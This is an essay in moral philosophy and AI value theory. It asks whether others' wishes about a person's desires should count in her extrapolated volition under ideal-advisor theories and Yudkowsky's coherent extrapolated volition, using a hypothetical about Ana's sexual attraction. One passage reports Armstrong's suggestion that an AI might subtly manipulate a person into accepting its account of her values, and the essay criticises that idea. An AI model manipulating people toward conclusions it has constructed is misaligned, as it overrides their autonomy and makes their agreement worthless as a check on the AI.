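# Whether other people's wishes about what you desire should shape your extrapolated values

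## The question and the terms

Several theories in ethics, and one well-known proposal for advanced AI, give weight to what a person would want if she knew more and had more time to reflect. Working this out is called extrapolation, and the resulting set of wants is her extrapolated volition. But people also have wishes about one another's wants. Parents hope that a child will come to love music, believers hope that their neighbours will come to want God, and many people wish that a friend would stop longing for someone who treats her badly. Anyone who extrapolates a person's wants has to decide whether other people's wishes about those wants should affect the result.

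Suppose Ana is sexually attracted only to men and is content with that. Ben wishes everyone, including Ana, were bisexual, but he makes no threats and proposes no laws. Should his wish affect what we say Ana would want after ideal reflection?

Wishes like Ben's also appear in print. Quillette's *The Philosophy of Pansexualism* (2020), an opinion essay, discusses whether lesbians should try to make their sexual desires more inclusive, to the extent that anyone can change such desires. According to the essay, if it is immoral to prefer some genitals to others, then pansexuality (attraction to people whatever their sex or gender) is a moral ideal as well as a category.

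### Extrapolation

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) explained extrapolation with an example. A man called Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks a friend for that box, but the friend knows that the diamond is in box B. Handing over box A would respect Fred's decision but, in Yudkowsky's view, fail to help him. Fred would have picked box B had he known where the diamond was, and he would later regret getting box A but be glad to have got box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even while he asks for box A.

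Part of the appeal of extrapolation comes from a familiar theory of well-being. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, a philosophy paper, describes the desire satisfaction theory, which holds that a person's life goes better to the extent that she gets what she desires. In its simplest form, the theory seems to imply that Fred benefits from receiving box A, since he wanted it. Extrapolation offers a way to fix this by counting the desires he would have if he knew where the diamond was.

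Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference entry on Yudkowsky's ideas, goes beyond missing facts to include considering more arguments and knowing oneself better. Its example is someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he does so out of goodness. If he could see all his own emotions at work, he would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind. Similarly, if Ben would drop his wish once he understood himself better, it poses no problem for Ana or anyone else. The hard case is one in which Ben would keep his wish after reflecting on it.

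Ana's case is harder than Fred's for another reason. Fred keeps his aim, the diamond, and corrects a belief about where it is, but Ana has made no such mistake. She may learn every fact about men, women and sexuality and still want exactly whom she wanted before, because her attraction probably does not rest on a belief that a fact could overturn. If ideal reflection changes her, the change will have to come mostly through argument, self-knowledge or the people she meets along the way, and Ben could influence any of these.

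Yudkowsky grades extrapolations by their distance from the present person. The distance is short if she would readily agree once someone explained the result, medium if she would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious in retrospect, and long if she would find it incomprehensible. The extrapolation that Fred would choose box B is short-distance. The extrapolation that Ana would want to be bisexual is medium-distance at best, because she is content as she is. It may also have what he calls spread, meaning it has no single predictable outcome. Ana might or might not end up with wider attractions, depending on which arguments she heard first and from whom.

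Yudkowsky warned people against extrapolating their friends' values more than a short distance. He thought that humans extrapolate one another unreliably and have an evolved tendency to meddle in other people's lives for their own good, so if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his answer. The warning seems to cover a claim by Ben that Ana would "really" want to be bisexual if she thought about it. But Yudkowsky held that different precautions apply to a superhuman AI, so his warning about friends does not settle the question.

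People also have preferences about their own preferences, or meta-preferences, such as a smoker's wish to be rid of the craving or Ana's wish to stay as she is. Yudkowsky gives meta-preferences a large role. In another of his cases, Fred decides to kill a man named Steve and offers a moral reason, but the real cause is hatred, and Fred sincerely hopes to become someone who does not hate. An extrapolated Fred with less hatred repudiates the killing and is horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the decision to kill Steve out of Fred's volition.

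A person's wishes about their own desires can properly reshape their extrapolated values. If Ana wished that she were bisexual, her wish would count for a great deal. Ben wishes the same thing about her, and the dispute is over how much it matters that the wish is his rather than hers.

Yudkowsky's proposal for AI, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), extends extrapolation to everyone. An extremely advanced AI would work out what existing humans would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together. It would act on the wants that agree and otherwise leave things alone. In Arbital's example, it would stop a rogue AI from turning people into paperclips but let people choose their own pizza toppings.

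CEV therefore involves aggregation, which means combining many people's preferences into one ranking or decision. Ways to do this include majority voting, adding up strengths of preference, and bargaining among representatives.

### Wishes about what another person desires

Ben could have preferences about what Ana gets, does or desires. For example, he might want her to receive a smaller share of an inheritance, to go on dates with women, or to desire women whether or not she ever acts on it. Here, "outside preference" means one person's preference about what another person desires or values. It is narrower than "external preference", the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's term for a preference about what other people do or get.

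If Ben gets his way over the inheritance or the dates, Ana ends up poorer or dates women, but she still wants the money and still wants men. Because her wants haven't changed, anyone who consults them can see that she lost and roughly how much that matters to her. But if Ben gets his way over her desires, the person whose wants we meant to consult becomes someone who wants what Ben wanted her to want, so she no longer objects.

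The test that worked for Fred fails here. Fred regrets box A and does not regret box B, so regret favors box B. Ana has no regrets about wanting only men, but if somebody had made her bisexual, she might be equally content and might look back on her old self with mild pity. Since each version of Ana endorses herself, their satisfaction gives no reason to choose one over the other. If both get what they desire in equal measure, the desire satisfaction theory rates their lives the same.

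Ben could reply that the measure is not equal, because a bisexual Ana has more people to fall in love with and so more chances of getting what she wants. That may be true, but by the same reasoning we should give people whatever desires are easiest to satisfy, and few would welcome that.

The order also matters, because Ana's objection is never counted if Ben's wish changes her wants before they are combined with his. If his wish enters only after she has finished reflecting, both are counted. Yudkowsky ran into a related difficulty when a correspondent asked whether the wisest people's vision might make a better goal than everyone's. He answered that an extrapolation has to start from a person's current self and current standards. He illustrated this by saying that you cannot ask what definition of the invented word "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier. Likewise, nobody can find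 out whether Ana should be bisexual, as Ben wishes, by asking a version of her who already is.

In practice the distinction isn't sharp, because changing what people do can also change what they want. A school that changes what children do all day also changes what they come to want, and after enough dinners with women, Ana might unexpectedly come to desire them. Still, someone who cares only about her behaviour can treat a change in her desires as a side effect, whereas Ben is aiming for that change.

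### Where Ben's wish can enter

Ben's wish can count as an influence on Ana while she reflects, as evidence about what is worth wanting, or as a vote when someone combines her volition with other people's. An argument for counting it in one of these ways does not by itself justify counting it in the others.

Ben's wish could shape Ana's extrapolated values by influencing her. Yudkowsky suggested that one might extrapolate a person by imagining her growing up for another fifty years and seeing what her opinions would be at the end. During those years, Ana would argue with Ben, admire him or tire of him, and notice what her friends praise. Yudkowsky wanted the model to include this kind of contact, and he rejected extrapolating the person she would become if she made her decisions "alone in a padded cell". In this model, Ben's wish has no weight of its own. It is one of many causes acting on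 Ana, and if her wants change, she has at least arrived at the new ones herself. How reassuring that is depends on how Ben influenced her, because decades of disapproval could change her wants just as a good argument could.

Ben's wish can instead serve as evidence. If he is thoughtful and knows a lot, the fact that he values bisexuality gives Ana some reason to suspect that she has missed something, much as a friend's love of a difficult composer is a reason to listen again. This evidence weakens as the extrapolation improves. On Arbital's account, the extrapolated person knows everything the AI knows and can consider all the arguments. That version of Ana would already know Ben's reasons, so she would learn little more about their merit from the fact that they persuaded him.

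She also has the replies to consider. The essay in Quillette points out that an ideal of attraction to everyone, taken literally, would have to cover traits such as body size, skin colour and race, as well as sex and gender. A reflective Ana could ask Ben why his own ideal stops where it does.

If Ben's wish counts as a vote, it can affect the result without persuading anyone. Suppose Ana has finished reflecting. She has heard everything, still wants only men, and wants to stay that way. Somebody then combines her volition with Ben's and everyone else's, under a rule that adds up strengths of preference. Ana's wish to stay as she is has a strength of 5, and the wish of each person who agrees with Ben has a strength of 1. Ana wins against four such people and loses against six, although nothing about her differs between the two cases.

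CEV is more complicated than this sum. Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%, and he wants an AI to need more agreement to steer people towards something specific than to prevent something. Both features would help Ana against a crowd with weak preferences, but they don't guarantee that one person would prevail against a large and determined crowd.

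A vote overrides Ana's extrapolated volition without changing it, whereas influence and evidence can change the volition itself. It is therefore consistent to let Ben and his arguments influence Ana's reflection while refusing him a vote on what she should desire.

### Six answers

Each of the main positions is compatible with Ana hearing Ben's reasons. They differ on whether his wishes about what she desires should also count as a vote on her extrapolated values, and on how much contact with other people her reflection should include.

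- Only Ana's own reflection should decide what she would want, so Ben may give her reasons but his wish carries no weight of its own.
- We should extrapolate Ana and Ben together, as people who grow and argue in each other's company, and act on whatever they and everyone else come to agree on.
- Every preference counts, whoever it is about, and Ben's wish about Ana goes into the total at its full strength alongside hers.
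- Preferences about other people should stay out of the total, which leaves Ben a say over his own life and none over Ana's desires.
- Each person should decide what concerns only herself, and if Ana's attractions are such a matter, her ranking settles society's ranking whatever Ben prefers.
- Preferences about a person need her consent: under a rule that Cederborg (2023) proposes in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, an AI would ignore Ben's wish unless it counts as concern for Ana's well-being or she would approve of the AI's taking it into account.

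## The view that only a person's own reflection should decide

Suppose Ben cares whom other people desire, and Ana has never heard of him. If his wish carries weight of its own in Ana's extrapolated volition, then when he stops caring, what she would want after ideal reflection changes even though nothing about her has. People who would extrapolate Ana's volition from Ana alone find this absurd. A claim about what Ana would want is a claim about Ana, so Ben's wish can matter to it only by making some difference to her.

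The purpose of extrapolation also supports this view. Extrapolation is meant to correct mistakes that a person would herself want corrected, and Ana's disagreement with Ben is not one of them. Someone might have other reasons to change Ana's wants to suit Ben, but they could not then present the result as what Ana would want.

### Informed desires and informed advice

The philosopher Richard Brandt developed one version of this view in a 1979 book. Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that Brandt proposed to call a thing good if a person would desire it after a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, she starts with the accepted science of her day, other facts supported by public evidence, and the principles of logic. She then vividly and repeatedly pictures every piece of this information that could affect particular desires. Brandt calls the desires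 that survive this process rational.

Brandt wanted information alone to change a person's desires, so he ruled out evaluative language, rewards, punishments, artificially induced feelings and the influence of anyone's prestige. Under these rules, Ben can tell Ana anything true about the lives of bisexual people. His wish is also a fact, so she can think about it as vividly as she likes. But he can't call her narrow-minded, threaten to end a friendship, or rely on her admiration for him. Yudkowsky's model, in which Ana grows up for another fifty years among other people, would allow all of these influences.

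Brandt's rules apply only to the reflection. Other people's praise and disapproval may have considerably influenced Ana's existing desires, and those desires count if she still has them after considering the facts.

Inferring a person's good directly from her informed desires can give the wrong answer. In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film and needs to look up when it starts. A fully informed version of her already knows the time and has no desire to look it up. Because the two need different things, the informed version's desires for herself are a bad guide to what the actual person should do.

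Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, therefore asks the informed self for advice. He imagines A+, a version of an actual person, A, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited imagination, and flawless reasoning about how to reach his ends. Railton then asks what A+ would want himself to want if he were in A's actual condition and circumstances. The answers rank A's possible interests, and something is non-morally good for A if it would satisfy one of those interests.

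Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus can see that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make him worse and that clear liquids would help. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find them. Having weighed all this, he might want Lonnie to want the clear liquids. Railton holds that drinking them is in Lonnie's interest because of facts about Lonnie, such as the state of his body, his tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, not because Lonnie-Plus recommends them. Lonnie-Plus recommends them because of those same facts.

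An Ana-Plus would likewise know whether Ana could come to desire women at all, what that would do to the rest of her life, and how she would feel about having changed. She would also know about Ben's wish, but only as part of Ana's circumstances, and it would be practically irrelevant if Ben were a stranger.

Ben's wish becomes more relevant if Ana lives in a small town where everyone shares it and shuns people who don't conform. Ana-Plus might then advise her to want women, for much the same reason that Lonnie-Plus recommends something Lonnie finds distasteful. A defender of Railton can answer that Ana-Plus would probably prefer that Ana move away or that the town leave her alone. But if neither is possible, the defender has to accept the advice. Ben's wish has no authority in Railton's account, but if enough people share it, they can affect Ana's life in ways that a sensible advisor would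 want her to avoid.

Railton allowed that some people may be made so that they need rather unappetizing things to flourish. He would rather call such ends cruel or philistine, when they are, than deny that they could be part of anyone's good. So even if Ben is right that wider attractions are more admirable, it doesn't follow that Ana's are bad for her.

### Desires about one's own life

Theories that define a person's well-being by her desires usually restrict which desires count. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, Hilary Greaves and Harvey Lederman point out that some preferences, such as those that lead a person to give to charity, are for things that don't seem to add to her own well-being. They therefore count only self-regarding preferences, the ones that concern her own life.

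In a well-known example, Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease, and strongly wanting her to recover. They never meet again, and much later she recovers without his knowing. It is hard to believe that her recovery makes his life go better. Mark Overvold reached the restriction by considering self-sacrifice. If whatever a person most wants is best for her, then a mother who knowingly dies to save her child has got what was best for her and sacrificed nothing. Overvold proposed counting only desires for outcomes that include the person herself as an essential part.

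Ben is not part of the outcome in which Ana desires women, so by Overvold's test her changing would not benefit him, however much he wants it. This removes one argument for giving his wish weight, that we harm Ben whenever we ignore it. He may be unhappy about Ana, and that counts because it is a fact about his own life. But a change in his attitude would relieve his unhappiness as well as a change in hers would.

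The restriction applies to well-being, but extrapolated volition covers more than well-being. Ana's volition can include whales surviving or a stranger recovering, because she may care about these things without gaining anything from them.

Greaves and Lederman call it a somewhat subtle matter where exactly to draw the line around self-regarding preferences. The line becomes very hard to draw if Ana loves Ben and wants to please him. Her wish that Ben be happy is about him, but her wish to be the one who makes him happy is about both of them, and it passes Overvold's test because it can't come true without her. Suppose she also wants to become bisexual because it would delight him. She wants a change in her own desires, which is as self-regarding as a want can be, but she wants it entirely for Ben's sake and would lose interest if he did.

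Excluding this want would overrule Ana about her own desires, even though the view is supposed to let her decide, but including it would let Ben's wish shape her volition. I think the view is better read as including the want, provided that it survives reflection. Ana-Plus would know whether Ben would be delighted, for how long, and whether Ana would come to resent it. A want that rested on a false hope of being loved more would probably not survive. One that did survive would be Ana's own, and the view allows people to give weight to others by choice.

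### Whether the informed person is still Ana

By the mid-1990s, theories of this kind were "enormously popular" (Loeb 1995) but also under attack. Rosati (1995), who named them Ideal Advisor accounts, argued that full information may change a person so much that her informed verdict would not bind her original self.

Her first argument, as Norlin (1995) describes it in a review, starts from the idea that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. To understand all of someone's options, the advisor may need emotional capacities that the person lacks. For example, if a woman freely points out her friends' faults, her advisor can grasp how much this hurts them only by empathizing with them. If the woman herself has no empathy, she may be unmoved by what her empathetic advisor wants, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed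 version of her would.

This objection is serious for Ana because Ana-Plus would need to be able to feel love for a woman to know fully what it is like. She might then have the attractions that Ben wanted Ana to have, and her advice would come from a person who had already changed. In that case, full information would have produced the change Ben wanted, even though nobody gave his wish any weight.

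Railton's advice model is a partial answer. Ana-Plus may love women, but we ask her what she would want if she were back in Ana's place, without those feelings. Railton conceded in a footnote that an informed self may be psychologically unable to set its own desires aside when it answers. He compared this to a measurement problem, since even asking people about their preferences tends to alter those preferences. He thought this was a reason to be cautious about claims that ignore the effect, but not to give up on such interests altogether.

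Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, adds a limit that helps Ana more. Ana-Plus, her informed self, can't reasonably want her to have a desire that would be irrational for her to have, so there must be some rational way for Ana to acquire it. Whether there is one depends on what Ana-Plus could reliably convey to her. If the whole case for desiring women rests on an experience that Ana-Plus could never convey to Ana, Ana-Plus has no reasonable basis for recommending that desire.

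Norlin suggests relaxing the demand for information. If "full information" meant everything the person herself is capable of knowing, her advisor would not need capacities that she lacks, and he thinks Rosati might accept the result. But the woman who hurts her friends would then get an advisor who can't feel their hurt either, and some people would say that her lack of empathy is what she needs advice about.

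Another reply concerns what belongs to a person. Rosati objected that full-information accounts identify someone with her current motives, although she may hold ideals that conflict with them. In the thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) answers her by treating those ideals as part of the person's motivation. An advisor would then have to take account of Ana's wish to stay as she is, and also of any wish she had to be more open to women.

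Rosati's second argument is that no coherent advisor could compare certain lives. Someone choosing between licorice and peach ice cream keeps the same tastes whichever she picks. But choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of determined obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to have, and normally only someone who is already the right sort of person for one of these lives can fully appreciate it. An advisor who could appreciate both would change so readily from one sort of person to the other that she would have no personality left with which to prefer either life. A life of wanting only men and a life of wanting both men and women may be more alike than these two, but it isn't obvious how alike they would have to be for an advisor to compare them. Norlin concludes that Rosati shows such an advisor is very hard to imagine, but not that she is impossible.

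Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, went further and called the approach unworkable. Murphy (1999) quotes his central worry, which is that the limitations these accounts idealize away do much to shape how we value things at all. The LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author sorts his case into four objections:

- A person's informed outlook would change over time, so she has many informed selves who may give conflicting advice, and any choice among them looks arbitrary.
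- If she must live some lives in order to judge them, and living one spoils her for judging another, she would have to forget each before starting the next. When all the memories return at once, she may no longer see a life as she saw it while living it.
- The process of forgetting and remembering might drive her insane.
- Having known such perfection, she might decide that her ordinary self would be better off dead, as we might feel about our own lives after severe brain damage.

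Crazy88 and the co-author reply that extrapolating a person for CEV is a more modest task than defining what is good for her. A definition has to be right in every case, but an AI trying to learn about Ana's values only needs to be reasonably accurate. It could simulate many versions of Ana, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths, and let a selection of them vote and trade with one another. This would let conflicting versions reach a decision without requiring amnesia. Crazy88 and the co-author admit that this approach may not remove the fourth objection, and that none of the voting versions would have lived every life being compared.

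They also note that somebody has to choose the members carefully, because if most possible paths led to madness, a random selection might produce a vote by the mad. On some paths Ana spends decades among Ben's friends, and on others she never meets anyone like them. Whoever chooses the mix of paths therefore also decides how many seats go to versions of Ana who came to share Ben's view, and nothing about Ana determines the right mix.

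Railton saw a related gap. He suggested that we might reach A+ through a series of small changes in belief, each with a fairly predictable effect on desire, but only if the order of the changes makes no difference in the end, which he called "a big 'if'". If the order does matter, then even when Ana reflects alone, there are several possible outcomes, and the facts about her do not determine which one she reaches.

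### Armstrong's shorter route

One response to these objections is to stay much closer to the actual person. In a 2019 research agenda, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed starting from one person at roughly one moment and constructing a utility function for her. This is a consistent numerical ranking of possible outcomes, including how she herself turns out.

Armstrong begins with partial preferences, which are comparisons that a person makes in her own mental model of a situation, usually between two possibilities that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. He looks inside the mind because behaviour alone cannot show what someone prefers. The same act could come from one desire pursued sensibly or from the opposite desire pursued badly. Each partial preference has a weight that reflects how strongly the person holds it.

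Ana has only a few such comparisons in mind at any moment. Armstrong fills in the rest with what he calls one-step hypotheticals, short questions that don't put her in an unusual state of mind. He keeps them short because questioning can create preferences as well as reveal them, and longer questioning can create more extreme ones. This excludes Ben's decades of persuasion. It also excludes most of what a long extrapolation would produce, unless Ana already wishes her preferences were more like the result of one.

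The next step is to group similar preferences, extend them to situations she has never considered, and add them up by weight. Armstrong treats preferences about what kind of person to be as more fragile than preferences about the world. He considers combining these identity preferences by a different formula, under which a severe loss on one is harder to make up with gains on the others. Ana's wish to remain the person she is would presumably be one of them.

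Her meta-preferences then raise the weights of the desires she endorses and lower the weights of those she disowns, but they don't automatically override her other desires. In Armstrong's example, a vague desire to fit in with some standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. Some meta-preferences concern the method itself, such as a wish that simple values count for more, and these can change how the sum is calculated.

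Armstrong did not claim that the result would be ideal. The process removes preferences that depend on false beliefs, but a selfish or bigoted person gets a selfish or bigoted utility function. By the same reasoning, Ben's utility function would still contain his wish about everyone's sexuality.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic reply, doubts that people's own meta-preferences are good enough to rely on so heavily. It argues that people often say things about how to reason about their values that would be disastrous if an AI carried them out, and that each further layer of such reasoning makes an AI less trustworthy. Suppose that at nineteen Ana adopted the principle that she should give up any desire she can't justify, and that she still sincerely holds it. She can't justify her attraction to men or her love of music. An AI that gave the principle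 enough weight would discard both on her own authority.

When a commenter raised a similar worry, Armstrong answered that he would give such people's ordinary preferences more weight than their meta-preferences. That would preserve Ana's music. But somebody has to judge which meta-preferences are bad enough to discount, and the standard for judging them can't come wholly from Ana, since her standards are in doubt. I don't see how a defender of the view can avoid this problem completely. The best defence is probably that correcting an obvious blunder in Ana's reasoning requires far less outside judgment than telling her whom to desire.

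Armstrong also thought people would almost inevitably reject a machine's finished account of what they really prefer, because they dislike having values imposed on them. He suggested involving the person in constructing the account. He also raised the possibility that, if we were confident the result was safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate her towards accepting it. That would undo much of the appeal of starting from Ana, because her agreement is useful evidence that the AI has understood her only if the AI hasn't manipulated her into agreeing.

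### Caring about other people

A volition built from Ana alone need not be selfish. If she cares about Ben's happiness, that concern is already part of her volition, at the strength she gives it. Adding Ben's happiness separately would make it count for more than it does to her, and the result would no longer describe what she wants. Some defenders of CEV similarly see no need to extrapolate animals' volitions, because the volitions of people who care about animals will include that concern.

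Critics of that argument reply that the animals' welfare would then depend entirely on human sympathy, and most people may not have much. This reply is weaker in Ben's case because he has an extrapolated volition of his own, so his interest in food, safety and company doesn't depend on Ana's sympathy. He loses only the influence his wish about Ana's desires might have had on her extrapolated volition, as the view intends.

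But if Ben's volition is worked out the same way, from Ben alone, it may well contain that wish. Nothing in Brandt, Railton or Armstrong's agenda removes the wish merely because it is about someone else. Armstrong's agenda leaves out how to combine different people's utility functions. Ben's wish could therefore still count against Ana's when their volitions are combined. To protect her, a defender of this view needs a further rule about which parts of Ben's volition should count.

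## The view that people should be extrapolated together

CEV combines people's volitions, but it also puts people in contact with one another while the AI is still working out what each of them wants. Yudkowsky wrote no special rule for wishes like Ben's. How CEV treats such a wish depends on the phrases of his definition, some of which describe changes to each person and some of which specify how the AI should combine the results.

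Ana and Ben both have some reason to settle for extrapolating everyone. Ana can't easily persuade a stranger that the AI should follow her extrapolated volition rather than Ben's, and Ben has the same problem. Arbital compares people in their position to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Each would object to an AI that assumed the other's figure, and neither would be happy with a number in between. They might still agree on an AI that weighs the evidence by sound rules, even though they expect different answers from it. The comparison is imperfect, because the electron has one mass and there may be no single answer about whom Ana should desire.

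### The clauses of the definition

The definition begins with what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", which concerns Ana's beliefs and reasoning. She would learn of Ben's wish, but this part of the definition doesn't give it any weight. Ben would also know more and think faster, and may change his mind about her.

The next phrase, "were more the people we wished we were", is ambiguous. It could mean that each person becomes more like the person she wishes to be or, since people also have wishes about one another, more like the person others wish her to be. An AI that read it the second way would include Ben's wish directly in Ana's extrapolation, imagining her as bisexual because he and others wanted her to be.

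Yudkowsky's explanation fits only the reading in which each person's wish is about herself. He says that we all have parts of ourselves we would change if we had the choice. In his example, Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, and Yudkowsky appeals to Fred's own hope of becoming someone who doesn't hate. Steve presumably also wishes that Fred hated him less, with excellent reason, but Yudkowsky never appeals to that wish. By the same standard, this phrase makes Ana more bisexual only if she wishes she were.

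Yudkowsky's phrase "had grown up farther together" lets other people shape a person's extrapolated values. He gave two reasons for including it. People predictably affect one another, so a model without contact would be less accurate, and he wanted the extrapolation to capture the social forces that make people nicer. A model built only for accuracy would include bullying and fashion as well as kindness. The second reason is a moral one, and it suggests being selective about which social influences to include.

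Yudkowsky did allow that CEV might judge some social influences "not worth extrapolating", such as searching out the most appealing trash-talk television show. Fifty years of disapproval from Ben's friends might be another. But on his account humanity's extrapolated volition makes this judgment, not Ana alone. If most people came to regard the disapproval as a healthy push towards openness, they would probably leave it in. The judgment is also circular, because people's views about which influences are healthy depend on the influences they have already had.

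Yudkowsky explains another phrase, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", as meaning that a person's volition should take into account only the desires and parts of her personality that she would want it to. The AI would check whether Fred wants a given desire included before working out what Fred's volition favours. Suppose Ana craves approval but dislikes the craving. She could have the AI leave it out, and Ben's disapproval would then influence her much less.

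Ana could not use her filter on Ben's wish, however, because the wish belongs to his volition and only he can remove it. He might do so if he came to think it presumptuous, but if he is proud of it, it stays.

The last phrase, "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", means that the whole process can rewrite or replace itself. People's combined volition might therefore lead to a new procedure that ignores wishes about other people's desires, or to one that gives those wishes more weight than before.

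### Spread, muddle and distance

Under the remaining phrases, the AI should act where the extrapolation converges and where people's wishes agree. Yudkowsky judged this by measures he called spread, muddle and distance, which he admitted were makeshift.

Spread is how unpredictable a person's volition is, and distance is how far it is from the person as she is now. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if she were offered one and complain if she weren't.

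Ana's volition about her own attractions is not muddled, because she would be content either way. It would be muddled if a straight Ana longed to be bisexual and a bisexual Ana longed to be straight. Her volition may well have a lot of spread, though. Ben, however, could be muddled. He may want everyone to be bisexual and also free of pressure about sex, and never have noticed that these wishes conflict.

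Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions that have little muddle or spread on the matter and face no strong disagreement. A person's wish adds more to coherence when it is felt more strongly or backed by a more settled philosophy. So if 60% of people vaguely liked the idea of universal bisexuality and 10% felt strongly that their attractions were their own business, the 10% might be enough to stop it.

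The rule that it takes more agreement to steer people than to prevent something also favours Ana. Futures in which everyone is bisexual are a small share of the possible ones, because they fix one trait for every person alive.

Ben would still need a great deal of agreement if he described his wish as only a wish to avoid a future in which anyone is closed to half of humanity. Yudkowsky's rule requires less agreement when the AI would have to rule out a narrower range of futures. Ben wants to avoid every future that contains even one person who is not bisexual, and that is nearly all of them.

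Ben's case is even weaker if it relies on what people would want in the distant future. Yudkowsky imagines that our very distant future selves will probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. By the same reasoning, if distant versions of humanity prized bisexuality for equally obscure reasons, the AI should leave Ana alone, though it might stop anyone from removing the capacity for bisexual attraction from the species.

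Yudkowsky also expected that people would want CEV to give emergency help and set a few background rules, without perfecting the details of individual lives. In Arbital's description, the AI leaves a matter alone when people's wishes about it don't agree, as with pizza toppings. On this view, the AI would most likely do nothing about Ana's attractions.

These protections are less secure than they look, because Yudkowsky revised the essay two days after writing it. He decided that the rules about how much agreement an action needs should not be fixed in the starting procedure, because he worried that they would make it too hard for people to replace a bad procedure with a better one. He came to regard the rules as guesses about what a pleasant future might include, and said they might appear in the starting procedure only if they didn't get in the way of replacing it. Ana would have these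 protections only if the starting procedure included them or people's combined volition chose them.

### A majority that wants to change a minority

Yudkowsky considered a much nastier version of Ben's wish. If only 20% of people turned out to care about fairness after extrapolation, the other 80% might vote to exclude them, or to "ensure that the 20% also grew into selfish bastards". The second vote would express a wish about what other people value. Yudkowsky called the outcome a real possibility under CEV as he then understood it.

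A correspondent found this alarming and wanted certain rights to hold regardless of what the majority thought. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn about such rights only from the people who believe in them. He asked whether the correspondent wanted a minority's belief in a right to have power over him if he didn't share it. The correspondent answered, "Not over me, but over themselves."

Ana would say the same, since she claims authority only over her own desires, not Ben's. Yudkowsky answered that giving each person this authority from the outset would itself settle a disputed moral question for everybody. He thought a collective procedure could later give power to individuals, whereas separate individuals could not change the terms on which they dealt with one another. He also doubted his own judgment, and said that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

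His argument from caution is weaker when the majority's wish is about what people want. Suppose the collective procedure first makes Ana bisexual and then gives everyone full authority over their own desires. By the time Ana gets that authority, she is happy with the change. She could reverse it but has no wish to, so the collective step was not really reversible for her.

Yudkowsky proposed a safeguard, a trusted person he called the Last Judge, who might look at the outcome before the AI acts and could only approve it or stop it. The judge would probably stop a world of torture, but it is less clear whether they would stop a world full of contented bisexual people.

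Yudkowsky was also unwilling to rule out every effect that people have on one another without consent. He gave the example of a six-month-old, who does not want to become an adult human. An AI that extrapolated the infant's mind in complete isolation might turn it into something very strange. Parents and nearly everyone else want infants to grow up human, and Yudkowsky thought this benevolent wish about what someone else should become might rightly prevail. Unlike the infant, Ana has a developed view about what she wants to be, and Ben's wish would override it.

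Arbital describes a fallback in case most people turn out to be selfish. The AI would extrapolate the project's contributors as a group, and this group could reject the result for humanity as a whole. The AI would then extrapolate everyone again, leaving out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's volitions and welfare if it had unchecked power. This would remove much cruelty. But Ben cares about Ana's welfare and would gladly hear what she wants, so the fallback would probably leave his wish in place.

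### Whether Ben would keep his wish

The man in Arbital's example who campaigned against green shoes stopped once he saw how bitter he was towards the people who wore them. Some wishes like Ben's would disappear in the same way. For example, Ben might want everyone to be bisexual so that nobody can mock him for his own bisexuality again, as people did when he was young. If he saw this clearly, he might realize that he wanted safety and respect, which Ana can give him while still desiring only men.

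Yudkowsky lists several reasons why disagreements might shrink. People may disagree because they have different beliefs about simple facts or have solved a problem badly. They may be acting on impulses that would matter less if they were the people they wish they were, or on decisions they would not want their volitions to include. Ben might think bisexual people are always happier, but he would drop that belief if it were false. If he mainly wants Ana to have plenty of love in her life, he might see easier ways for her to get it after more thought.

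Ben's wish could survive all of this if he is benevolent. Suppose he has no hidden bitterness, knows the facts, and thinks that being able to love people of any sex is good in itself. He wants Ana to have that ability as he might want her to enjoy music. Self-knowledge would only show him that he means well. He might still give up the wish if he also hoped to become someone who lets his friends be, but some kind and thoughtful people have no such hope.

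Yudkowsky suggested that kindness helps wishes to agree. He argued that the wishes of groups that hate each other cancel out, while those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who love everyone, add up like the light in a laser. This seems right for wishes that people be safe and fed, but it is less convincing for wishes about what people should want. Ben lovingly hopes that Ana will come to desire women, and her devout aunt lovingly hopes that she will come to desire nobody but a husband. Their wishes conflict even though both of them love everyone.

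### Other minds as evidence

One argument for extrapolating people together is that different people make different mistakes about what is worth wanting. Suppose Ana cares about what is truly worth wanting, but suspects that her own mind is unreliable at finding out. She could treat other people like unreliable calculators working on the same sum. Because their mistakes differ, looking at many of them may reveal the right answer better than looking only at her own. The best way to discover Ana's values might then be to examine as many minds as possible, including Ben's. This argument doesn't depend on fairness or on giving Ben a vote.

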